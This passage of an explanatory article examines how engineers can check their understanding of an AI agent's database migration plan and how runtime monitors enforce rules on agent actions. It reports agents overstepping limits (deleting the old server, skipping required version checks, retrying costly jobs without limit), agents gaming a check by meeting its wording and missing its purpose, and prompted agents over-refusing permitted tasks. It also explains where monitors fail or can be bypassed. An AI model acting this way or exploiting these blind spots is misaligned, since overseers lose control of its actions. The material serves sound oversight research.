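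An overseer therefore doesn't need to understand a step's inner workings if they can inspect its inputs, outputs and limits. In step 4 of the database plan, for example, the engineer only needs to know that the input is the old server after writes stopped, that the output is a complete and unaltered set of records, and that the program can read the old server but not change it. The engineer doesn't need to know in what order the program copies the tables or whether it compresses them. On the night the orders were lost, the engineer could have caught the problem by checking the input, without knowing more about copying programs.

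Step 5 is different because its output is a claim. "The databases match" could mean that the program compared every field of every record or compared two lists of tables, and no later step would reveal which. So the engineer must know what the program compares and what it counts as a match.

The engineer could partly get around this by changing one customer's address in a spare copy and seeing whether the comparison reports it. That would test the program from the outside, but only for altered addresses.

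Step 3 falls in between. If the shop's website rejects a test order, the engineer knows that customers can't place orders there, but a nightly program could still be writing to the database by another route. The engineer needs a list of the programs that can change the data and some evidence that the stop applies to each one, but doesn't need to know how the stop works internally.

| Step | What can stay opaque | What the engineer has to know |
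|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Back up and test-restore | The backup's format | When the agent made the backup, and whether the restored copy works |
| 3. Stop writes | The command the agent uses | Which programs can change the data, and whether the stop covers them all |
| 4. Copy the data | The order and speed of copying | Where the data comes from, whether all of it arrives, and what the program can change |
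| 5. Compare | How the program divides up the work | Which records and fields it compares, and what it counts as a match |
| 6. Switch traffic | Most of the network settings | Whether the match still holds, and how to switch back |
| 7. Keep the old server | Which machine holds the data | Whether the original data is still usable, and who or what could change or delete it |

At a minimum, the engineer has to know what condition each step should produce, what evidence apart from the agent's own report would confirm it, and how late a failure could be discovered and still be reversed. The engineer also needs to understand a step's inner workings when the agent has produced the evidence itself, or when a mistake could become permanent before anyone sees it.

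Checking inputs and outputs can still miss side effects, such as the double charging by the copied billing program. The engineer could find that program by studying everything the agent copies, but it would take less effort to cut the old server's connection to the payment system when traffic switches. The old server then couldn't charge anyone, even if nobody remembered the program was there.

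## How can an overseer's understanding be tested?

An engineer can recite the purpose of all seven steps and still make a bad decision when something unexpected happens. A prediction probe is meant to reveal this weakness in advance. The engineer reads about a situation the plan did not foresee and says what should happen next. The researcher Lawrence Shattuck gave 16 company commanders a similar test based on an imaginary battle.

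### Seventeen matches or eleven?

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes an experiment with four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. As far as they knew, they were just practicing writing orders.

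An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could no longer complete their missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the second, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the intent statement contained enough information to guide the decision. The battalion commanders said how they expected each company commander to respond, the company commanders gave their actual responses, and the battalion commanders compared the two.

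This produced 32 responses, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 matched their intent. Shattuck thought six of those should not count. In three, the company commander misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

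The company commanders had already given backbriefs, so the Army's usual check had not prevented these mismatches. Some had worked for their battalion commander for a week and others for as long as 21 months, but this made no apparent difference to the results.

Company commanders whose responses matched had first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were and referred to the intent statement. The others generally didn't mention the statement. Some of them also made tactical errors, waited for more information before acting, or kept to their assigned mission after events had made it obsolete. In a few cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a military term meant. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean the person misunderstood the purpose, so it is worth asking how they reached that answer.

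Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, questions how the experiment defined a match. The battalion commanders compared each response with one expected action, but an intent statement usually allows several. The three responses "along the right lines" may have been within the intent, and so may some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected. Counting those three as matches and excluding only the coincidences gives 14 matches, or 44%. This figure is probably fairer, because mission command is supposed to let subordinates find their own solutions.

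Neither figure is precise. Even if the 32 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 11 matches would run from about 20% to 52%. The responses came from only four battalions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Shattuck tested people who had to carry out someone else's plan. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares them to staff in air traffic control and nuclear control rooms, who also have to adapt a distant supervisor's plans to local conditions. An engineer approving steps that an agent wrote is in much the same position, so a colleague could give the engineer the same kind of test.

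### Practicing with "what if" questions

Company commanders often train their subordinates with "what if" questions, but researchers who interviewed them found that many tended to ask one question after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit the commander's intent. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, designed a folding pocket card to slow them down. Following the card, the commander makes up a scenario, changes it with a "what if" question, and asks for both the subordinate's response and the thinking behind it. They discuss the answer before moving to another question.

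The researchers tried this with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team answered a set of questions, spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing one tactical and one social scenario, and then answered questions again. Subordinates' answers matched their leader's more closely the second time, and the teams also reported greater cohesion. Seventy percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

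The study had no comparison group, so an hour of ordinary conversation might have done as much good, or people might have improved because they had already answered similar questions. Some teams were captains on a course, with a leader chosen at random, and they may have had more to learn about each other than an established team would. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone made better decisions in a later exercise.

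Still, the method takes little time, since the card was meant for sessions of 5 to 15 minutes. An engineer could spend that long on a few "what if" questions with a colleague before approving the database plan.

### Why not just ask the engineer?

People tend to overrate how well they can explain a mechanism, so asking engineers whether they understand the plan would be quicker than testing them but less reliable. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers, locks and flush toilets. Participants' ratings fell after they tried to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

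The effect was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and largely absent for procedures and the plots of films. So an engineer may be rightly confident about the order of the seven steps but overconfident about how the comparison would reveal a missing record. Asking for a written explanation before approval can expose the difference. An engineer who can only write "it checks that they're the same" still has time to find out what the program compares.

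### Pausing the work to ask questions

Human-factors researchers have a more demanding test of whether someone is following events, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then checks their answers against the simulation's record.

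For the database move, a colleague could replay the night when the payments team reopened the shop, freeze it at a quarter past two and ask:

- Has the old server received any orders since writes stopped?
- Which later steps does that endanger?
- If the agent carries on, what will be missing from the new server after the switch?

Unlike a written probe, this test requires the engineer to have noticed the new order. A replay is also safer than freezing the real move, which would keep the shop closed longer.

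In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) examined 243 studies and reported a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, 73% for questions asked while the work continues, and 64% for a related method that also times the answers and leaves the screens on. Sensitivity here means, roughly, how often a measure detected a difference between the conditions a study compared.

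However, Endsley was evaluating her own technique. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) also object that the review, first published online in 2019, used statistical significance to select and score published results on how situation awareness relates to performance. This makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large.

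*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier reviews of these measures. Many of those reviews covered only one tool or field, which makes it hard to establish best practice. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so people who answer these questions well tend to do better work, but there are many exceptions.

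### Predicting what a model will do

AI researchers instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's behavior, a property they call simulatability. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a person reads a model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. If the model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the person should expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

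When people used GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations to predict the models' answers to related yes-or-no questions, they were right only about 80% of the time. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then said that pork belly would not be hard to find. People predicted the models' answers no better from explanations they found more plausible.

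Newer tests measure what the explanation adds. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the model's original answer and the changed question, then makes a second prediction with the explanation as well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same design and express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

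gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models, explanations produced 11 to 37% of the possible gain in predictors' accuracy. But about 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

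The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the formula above, this is about 5% of the possible gain, although the questions and models differed from those in the other study. With explanations, the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

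Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Persuasive but irrelevant details sometimes led participants to abandon correct predictions. An engineer who has just read a clear explanation of the database plan may also feel much better prepared when they are not.

Because testing people is slow and expensive, researchers often test a model instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains one model to predict another's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. When substitute models had to predict how another model would classify texts, they scored above 70% on several datasets without any explanations or examples, apparently by relying on prior knowledge of the task.

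When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", the best-scoring explanation just revealed the hidden names and contained no information about how the model made its decisions. In Hong and Roth's study, the model used in place of people matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. So if another AI model can answer questions about the database plan after reading the agent's explanation, that is weak evidence that the engineer could.

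Most of these tests use questions with a few fixed answers, but an agent can carry out a step in many ways. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts such tests to open-ended writing by checking whether the model's output falls within the range a reader would expect. A test of an overseer likewise needs to allow for a range of expected actions.

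An overseer can also predict an agent's behavior without knowing whether that behavior is acceptable. For example, an engineer might correctly predict that the agent will load the ten o'clock backup but not see the harm in doing so.

### Six probes for the database move

The probes below therefore ask what should happen. For each one, the engineer first writes an answer and a reason, then chooses one of three responses:

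- **Go ahead:** the agent's proposal serves the purpose of the plan.
- **Hold to the plan:** the proposal doesn't serve the purpose, but the written steps still do.
- **Halt:** the written steps are no longer enough, so the work has to stop until someone fixes the problem.

| Probe | Situation | Right response | Reason required for the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked step | The spare machine is broken. The agent proposes to test the backup on the empty new server, then wipe it before copying. | Go ahead | Copying needs a backup that works, and another machine can show this. The wipe keeps the old backup from passing as the new copy. |
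| Early success | The databases match at half past two. The agent proposes to reopen the shop on the old server until the switch at four. | Hold to the plan | New orders would reach only the old server, so the databases would no longer match at the switch. |
| Failed assumption | Ten minutes after writes stop, a table of loyalty points on the old server gains a row. The agent is about to start copying. | Halt | Some program is still writing, and copying, comparing and switching all need the data to stay the same. |
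| Harmless change | The disk is busy, so the agent makes the backup at eleven instead of ten. The test restore will still finish before copying begins. | Go ahead | Copying needs a tested backup, and nothing depends on the agent making it at ten. |
| Loophole | On the second night, a routine clean-up will delete canceled orders from the old server. The agent plans to allow it because step 7 only says to keep the server. | Halt | Staff need the original data, unaltered, to recover from faults that appear during the week. |
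| Tempting shortcut | At four, a tenth of the records are still uncompared. The agent proposes to switch on time and compare the rest during the week. | Hold to the plan | The switch needs a match on every record. Afterwards, customers will change the new records, so a difference may not mean the copy was faulty. |

The engineer gets a point only if both the response and the reason are right. The wording of the reason doesn't matter, but the engineer has to identify what is at stake and why it matters later. "The plan says so" and "better safe than sorry" don't earn the point. Each response is right for two of the six probes, so an engineer who halts every time will do no better than chance.

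The scorer should also record the response and the reason separately. A right response with a wrong reason is like the three coincidences in Shattuck's experiment, and the engineer may do worse in a slightly different situation. If the response is wrong but the reason is good, it should be discussed with the engineer. In the first probe, an engineer might halt because wiping the new server would take until morning, which the person who wrote the probe may not have known.

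### What does a score of eight out of ten mean?

Suppose a colleague writes four more probes and the engineer chooses the right response to eight of the ten. Someone guessing among three responses would do at least that well with probability:

P = [45 × 2² + 10 × 2 + 1] / 3¹⁰ = 201 / 59,049 ≈ 0.003

There are 45 ways to get exactly eight right and 10 ways to get exactly nine right. The engineer almost certainly wasn't guessing, and requiring a correct reason makes a lucky pass even less likely.

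But ruling out guessing is a low bar. The engineer's true accuracy is the share they would get right over a very large number of similar probes. A standard way to estimate it from a small sample is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of right answers, n is the number of probes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. The engineer might be excellent or might be wrong half the time. Other scores give:

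| Score | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 out of 6 | 0.001 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| 8 out of 10 | 0.003 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 32 out of 40 | Less than one in a million | 0.65 to 0.90 |

A pass mark of eight out of ten would also wrongly fail about 7% of engineers whose true accuracy is 90% and wrongly pass about 5% of those whose true accuracy is 50%. An engineer could reach 50% by ruling out one response each time and guessing between the other two, so all three responses have to be plausible.

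These calculations assume that the probes are independent and resemble the situations that might arise. But a colleague picks them, and may overlook the same dangers as the engineer. The total score can also hide a specific gap in understanding. If both wrong answers concern the comparison in step 5, the engineer should learn how that comparison works before approving the plan, however good the score. Forty probes would be too many for one night's work. A handful can reveal such a gap, but can't establish that the engineer is competent.

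### Does passing predict noticing?

None of these studies tested whether people who do well on prediction probes catch more departures in an agent's work. They may not always do so, because in a probe the engineer is given the important fact, such as the new row in the loyalty table. To notice that row during the move, the engineer would also need evidence of it and would have to be paying attention. A low score is therefore a clear warning, but an engineer with a high score may still miss the evidence or see it too late.

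Researchers could test this by asking engineers to answer probes and then review recordings of agents at work. Some recordings would contain harmful departures and others harmless changes. In at least one, the agent would follow every step and still lose orders. If the probes are useful, high scorers should catch more of the harmful cases without raising more false alarms.

Experienced engineers might do better on both tasks for unrelated reasons, such as reading logs faster. A stronger experiment would teach the purpose of each step to a randomly chosen half of the participants and give the others the same amount of time to study only the steps. If the first group scored higher on the probes but caught no more departures, passing the probes would be weak evidence that someone can catch departures.

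### Who decides the right answer?

The battalion commanders in Shattuck's experiment could say what they had wanted because they had written the orders. When an agent writes the plan, it is less clear who should grade the engineer's answers. If the agent does, it could mark the engineer wrong for noticing a mistake in the plan.

An experiment can answer some questions. For example, a colleague can find out whether a late row in the loyalty table would reach the new server by adding one to a test database and running the copying program. Other answers depend on what the company wants. The engineer or the manager can decide whether customers may lose a night's loyalty points, but the agent can't.

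For the remaining probes, two experienced colleagues could write their answers separately, preferably before reading the agent's explanation. They won't always agree. When Chen and colleagues had people infer a model's answers from its explanations, agreement between them was 0.50 on one set of questions and 0.27 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two colleagues disagree on a probe, it shouldn't count toward the engineer's score, but it may still be the most useful one to discuss, because it may have exposed a question the plan leaves open.

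### Keeping the answers from being rehearsed

A probe loses its value once the engineer has seen the answer. If the agent's explanation of step 3 mentions that a loyalty program might keep writing, the third probe tests only whether the engineer remembers reading it. The same will happen if a company requires staff to pass the probes before they can approve a plan and they start sharing the answers.

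Someone therefore has to write new probes for each important plan. An AI model could draft them quickly, but it should be a different model from the one that wrote the plan, which might miss the same dangers again when writing the probes. The engineer should answer without a chatbot's help, because the probes are meant to test the engineer's own understanding.

Pairs of similar probes make memorized answers less useful. In one version, the backup is made late, at eleven, but this is harmless because the test restore finishes before copying begins. In the other, the restore will take until two, and the agent proposes to start copying at half past midnight. Here the engineer should hold the agent to the plan, because copying would begin before anyone knew whether the backup worked. Someone who has learned only that a late backup is harmless will get the second version wrong. Giving credit only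 when both answers are right also cuts the chance of passing by guessing from one in three to one in nine.

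## What can rules checked during execution catch?

Even an engineer who answers every probe correctly can't watch continuously during the week when the old server must stay. A runtime monitor, a program that checks an execution while it happens, can run all week, but someone first has to specify what it should check. The engineer might choose an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the execution, such as always having an intact copy of the original data. Another option is a tripwire, an event or threshold that pauses the work or raises an alert, such as an order arriving after writes stop.

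*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers a check, the condition to check, and the response if the condition holds. In one example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a family member, the user has to confirm the transfer. The monitor that checks the rules runs between the agent and its tools, so it can hold the transfer until the user answers. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider.

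The monitor could check for an intact copy whenever the agent is about to delete or change anything on the old server. The hard part is turning "intact" into a predicate, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. The monitor might calculate a checksum (a short code that changes if the data does) for the old database when writes stop, and count a copy as intact only if its checksum matches.

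### Rules about order

Many of the engineer's concerns are about the order of events. Switching traffic is fine after a successful comparison and dangerous before one, though the command is the same. Temporal logic offers a compact way to write such rules. The monitor treats the agent's trajectory as a finite trace, a list of events that eventually ends, and evaluates every predicate at each event. Four operators describe how the predicates may change along the trace:

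| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next event | The agent's next action is to pause |
| F p | p is true now or at some later event | The agent eventually switches traffic |
| G p | p is true now and at every later event | An intact copy always exists |
| p U q | q eventually becomes true, and p is true until then | The agent doesn't switch until there is a match |

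With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the engineer could write three rules:

- **Copy rule:** G copy. Some machine other than the new server always holds the original data intact.
- **Switch rule:** (¬switch U match) ∨ G ¬switch. The agent switches traffic only after a successful comparison.
- **Deletion rule:** (¬delete U week) ∨ G ¬delete. The agent doesn't delete the old server until seven days after the switch.

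The switch rule needs its second half because p U q requires q to happen eventually. Without that half, an agent that never got a match and rightly never switched would break the rule.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a monitor that uses rules of this kind. A standard method converts each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads events. The automaton for the switch rule needs only two states besides violation:

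| Current state | Comparison succeeds | Agent asks to switch | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match yet | Move to "matched" | Violation | Stay |
| Matched | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The monitor has to remember only the current state, so checking the ten-thousandth event takes no longer than checking the first.

After each event, a rule has one of four verdicts. It is permanently satisfied if no later event could break it, and permanently violated if no later event could repair it. Otherwise it is provisionally satisfied or provisionally violated, and a later event could change the verdict. ContrAgent blocks an action only when the violation is permanent.

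### A good run and a bad run

On a good night, the monitor reaches these verdicts:

| Event | Copy rule | Switch rule | Deletion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the backup | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far |
| The agent test-restores it | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far |
| The agent stops writes | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far |
| The agent copies the data | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far |
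| The comparison succeeds | Holds so far | Holds for good | Holds so far |
| The agent switches traffic | Holds so far | Holds for good | Holds so far |
| Seven days pass and the plan ends | Holds for good | Holds for good | Holds for good |

The copy rule stays provisional until the end, because the agent could destroy the last copy at any time. On a bad night, the agent tries to switch too early and later tries to save the rental fee:

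| Event | Copy rule | Switch rule | Deletion rule | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes steps 1 to 4 | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far | Allows each step |
| The comparison finds 312 orders missing | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far | Allows the comparison |
| The agent asks to switch traffic | Holds so far | Broken for good | Holds so far | Blocks the switch |
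| The agent copies again, and the comparison succeeds | Holds so far | Holds for good | Holds so far | Allows both |
| The agent asks to switch traffic | Holds so far | Holds for good | Holds so far | Allows the switch |
| On day two, the agent asks to delete the old server | Broken for good | Holds for good | Broken for good | Blocks the deletion |

The switch rule recovers from being "broken for good" because the first switch was blocked, and ContrAgent removes blocked actions from the trace it checks. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) explains why this matters. A monitor that counts attempts as well as effects would keep reporting a violation after the first blocked request, and could refuse the valid switch an hour later. The attempt still belongs in the log, since the engineer will want to know that the agent tried to switch with 312 orders missing.

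The copy rule would also have saved the data on the night the agent wiped both the old server and the spare machine because each held a copy of the other's data. A monitor that updated its count of intact copies after each wipe would have allowed the first and blocked the second.

### What a monitor can't enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation is evident after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

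The proof relies on a monitor being unable to look ahead. Suppose a policy accepts a complete run but rejects its first half. The program might stop at the halfway point, and the monitor can't predict whether it will. To be sure of enforcing the policy, the monitor has to halt the program, which also prevents the complete run that the policy accepts. A halting monitor can therefore exactly enforce a policy only if every beginning of an acceptable run is also acceptable.

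The three database rules meet this condition, but "the agent eventually switches traffic" (F switch) does not. If the agent hasn't switched by two in the morning, the rule is still unmet, but the agent may switch at four. Halting it at two would guarantee the failure the monitor was meant to prevent. Properties that require something good to happen eventually are called liveness properties. When the trace ends, a monitor can check whether they were satisfied, but by then it is too late to halt the agent.

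A deadline can turn such a goal into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, no finite run can violate "nobody waits forever", but a run violates "nobody waits longer than a set time" as soon as someone's wait passes the limit. The engineer could similarly require that customers be able to place orders by six. However, Schneider adds that a halting monitor can't enforce every safety property. At six the monitor would detect that the shop was still closed, but halting the agent wouldn't open it.

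An agent that does nothing satisfies the copy, switch and deletion rules. These rules protect the company from losing its data, but the plan's purpose was to have a server ready for the holiday sale, and blocking actions won't get the server ready.

Some questions about a run also depend on what would have happened in other runs. As Basin (2012) summarizes Schneider's result, a monitor must be able to judge a run from that run's sequence of actions alone. Schneider shows that rules about information flow don't meet this requirement, because they depend on how a program's outputs would vary with its secrets. For the same reason, a monitor that sees only one run can't tell whether a disk warning caused an agent to shut down a server.

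### Broken assumptions and broken guarantees

When something goes wrong, the agent may not be responsible. ContrAgent therefore writes its rules as assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption states what the agent's surroundings must provide, and the guarantee states what the agent must do as long as they provide it. For the database, the contract might assume that no order arrives between stopping writes and switching traffic, and guarantee that the agent switches only after a match. ContrAgent tracks both parts:

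| Assumption | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken for good | Any verdict | The environment has failed, and the contract no longer binds the agent |
| Not broken for good | Broken for good | The agent has violated the contract |
| Not broken for good | Not broken for good | The contract remains in force |

If the payments team reopens the shop at two, the monitor reports a failed assumption. If the agent tries to switch without a match while the shop is closed, the monitor reports a violation by the agent. The engineer needs to know which one happened, because the first requires a new plan and the second a closer look at the agent. Army staffs make a similar distinction between a variance and a deviation for the same reason.

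But this contract would excuse missed replanning. Once the shop reopens, the assumption has failed and the agent no longer owes anything, so an agent that sees the late order and carries on commits no violation. To catch that, the engineer has to make the late order a trigger inside the guarantee:

G (late order → X pause)

The arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". ContrAgent would then tell the agent to pause and would reject any other next action. A late order can release the agent from a duty or create one, so the engineer has to decide which before writing the contract.

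ContrAgent can also handle a duty without a deadline, such as messaging the engineer after the move. The duty stays pending while the session continues. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duty and reports a violation if the agent still hasn't done it.

### How well ContrAgent works

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

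| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Prompting and the second model prevented as much harm as ContrAgent, or nearly as much, but partly by refusing legitimate requests. Longer procedures made this problem worse. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of it. With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks instead of 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Current models probably follow long procedures better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so the gap may now be smaller.

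The other three tests used recorded runs:

- **AgentDojo** contains runs in which hostile text tries to redirect an agent. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of these attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks it missed didn't lead to a harmful tool call, so it had nothing to block.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent identified 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its warnings were correct.
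- **τ²-bench** scores customer-service agents by their final result. Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field. But it never completed a task four times without breaking at least one procedural rule.

Almost all of the last result came from one rule, which forbids an agent to write to the customer and use a tool in the same turn. Between 97 and 99% of the successful runs broke it. When the researchers left it out, the share of tasks that Claude completed four times without a violation rose from zero to 59, 26 and 19% in the three fields, compared with 60, 36 and 25% when runs were judged by results alone. A count of broken rules is therefore a poor measure of harm unless someone considers what each rule is for.

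These tests mainly show that ContrAgent enforces rules that someone has already stated. SOPBench supplies its procedures in a precise form, and the AgentDojo rules used each task's reference solution to determine which targets were legitimate. Xiao and Liu are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

### What AgentSpec, Agent-C and VIGIL can express

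*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has built-in terms for calls that must come before or after others and can read the current state of the tools. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can require two steps to concern the same object. Both check actions against the rules using a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true.

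| System | What its rules can express | A rule for the database move |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A condition to check when a given event occurs | When the agent asks to delete the old server, get the engineer's approval |
| Agent-C | The order of tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and the current state of the tools | Before a switch, a comparison must have succeeded, and the shop must still be closed |
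| VIGIL | The order of events, and whether they concern the same object | Before traffic goes to a server, a successful comparison must have covered that server |

AgentSpec has no special terms for the order of events, so a programmer who wanted the switch rule would have to write code that searches the earlier events. Agent-C's access to current state fixes a flaw in the switch rule, which stays satisfied after one successful comparison even if new orders then arrive. VIGIL's rule would catch an agent that compared the old database with the test restore on the spare machine, then switched traffic to a new server that nobody had compared.

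Li and colleagues built VIGIL to catch a similar mistake in software for self-driving cars. An agent had to estimate the camera's motion, check that estimate, and use it to pick out moving objects. It skipped the check but validated the format of its final output. A monitor that checked only for some earlier validation could have accepted this, but VIGIL checks that the agent validated that particular estimate.

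The systems' results are hard to compare because each team used different tests. AgentSpec, using rules that Wang and colleagues wrote from descriptions of the risks, detected over 90% of the unsafe programs a coding agent tried to run. It also stopped a simulated household robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks, while the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%.

Agent-C enforced every rule in simulated retail and airline service because it blocks any call that would break one. A more informative result is that agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more tasks within the rules with Agent-C, rising from 77 to 80% in retail and from 42 to 44% for the airline. When Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to produce another, so a blocked agent often finds a permitted way to do the task. Agents built on an open model, Qwen3-32B, took 44% longer per task with Agent-C.

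Li and colleagues ran several monitors on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a written policy. Besides AgentSpec, they included Progent, which gives each tool a list of permitted uses, and Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run:

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

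VIGIL's advantage comes from catching violations that span several steps. VIGIL and the judge were practically tied on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the problem. Each team's system also won that team's comparison, partly because researchers choose tests that suit the problem they set out to solve. AgentSpec did far better in its developers' tests than in VIGIL's.

VIGIL found problems in products that people use. Li and colleagues ran it on 216 executions of "skills", packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or outdated. The agent went ahead even though the version check hadn't confirmed a suitable version. In another, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting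 failed jobs to expensive processors.

### Violations that escape

If a monitor had taken the agent's report of a match as its predicate on the night the orders disappeared, all three rules would have held:

| Rule | What the monitor would have recorded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copy rule | The old server's data was intact all week | True, but nobody used it to recover the orders |
| Switch rule | A successful comparison came before the switch | The comparison covered only the lists of tables |
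| Deletion rule | The agent deleted the old server on the eighth day | True, and this destroyed the only copy of the orders |

The switch rule failed because the agent technically satisfied the rule's predicate without serving its purpose. A better predicate would use the result of a separate program that compared every record on the two servers.

Some predicates can't be settled with certainty. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent about to send two messages' contents to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance that each message contains company secrets at 45% and 25%. A monitor that treats anything below 50% as safe will clear both. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one contains secrets is:

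1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 0.59

The total risk could be as high as 70% if the messages never contain secrets together. The system keeps the probabilities, so it doesn't lose information at each step, and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the total risk. That limit still depends on the classifier's probabilities being right.

A monitor can also lack the information it needs. Ferrando states that if two histories look the same to a monitor but call for different answers, no monitor with the same information can always be right. For example, if the log records only "copy complete", copying from the live server looks identical to loading the backup, although one is safe and the other loses orders. Recording the source of each copy would distinguish them. A monitor could block both, but it would then stop every good move as well.

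Effects can also occur where the monitor can't observe them. VIGIL missed a violation in one run where an agent called a script that archived a file and then deleted the original without the integrity check that the policy required. The monitor recorded only the call to the script, not the two steps inside it. In the database move, the copy of the billing program on the new server could charge customers twice without the agent calling any tool. The payments team can also reopen the shop through its own system, so a monitor on the agent's tools couldn't prevent that. Ferrando's proof that blocking prevents harm applies only if every relevant effect has to pass through the monitor.

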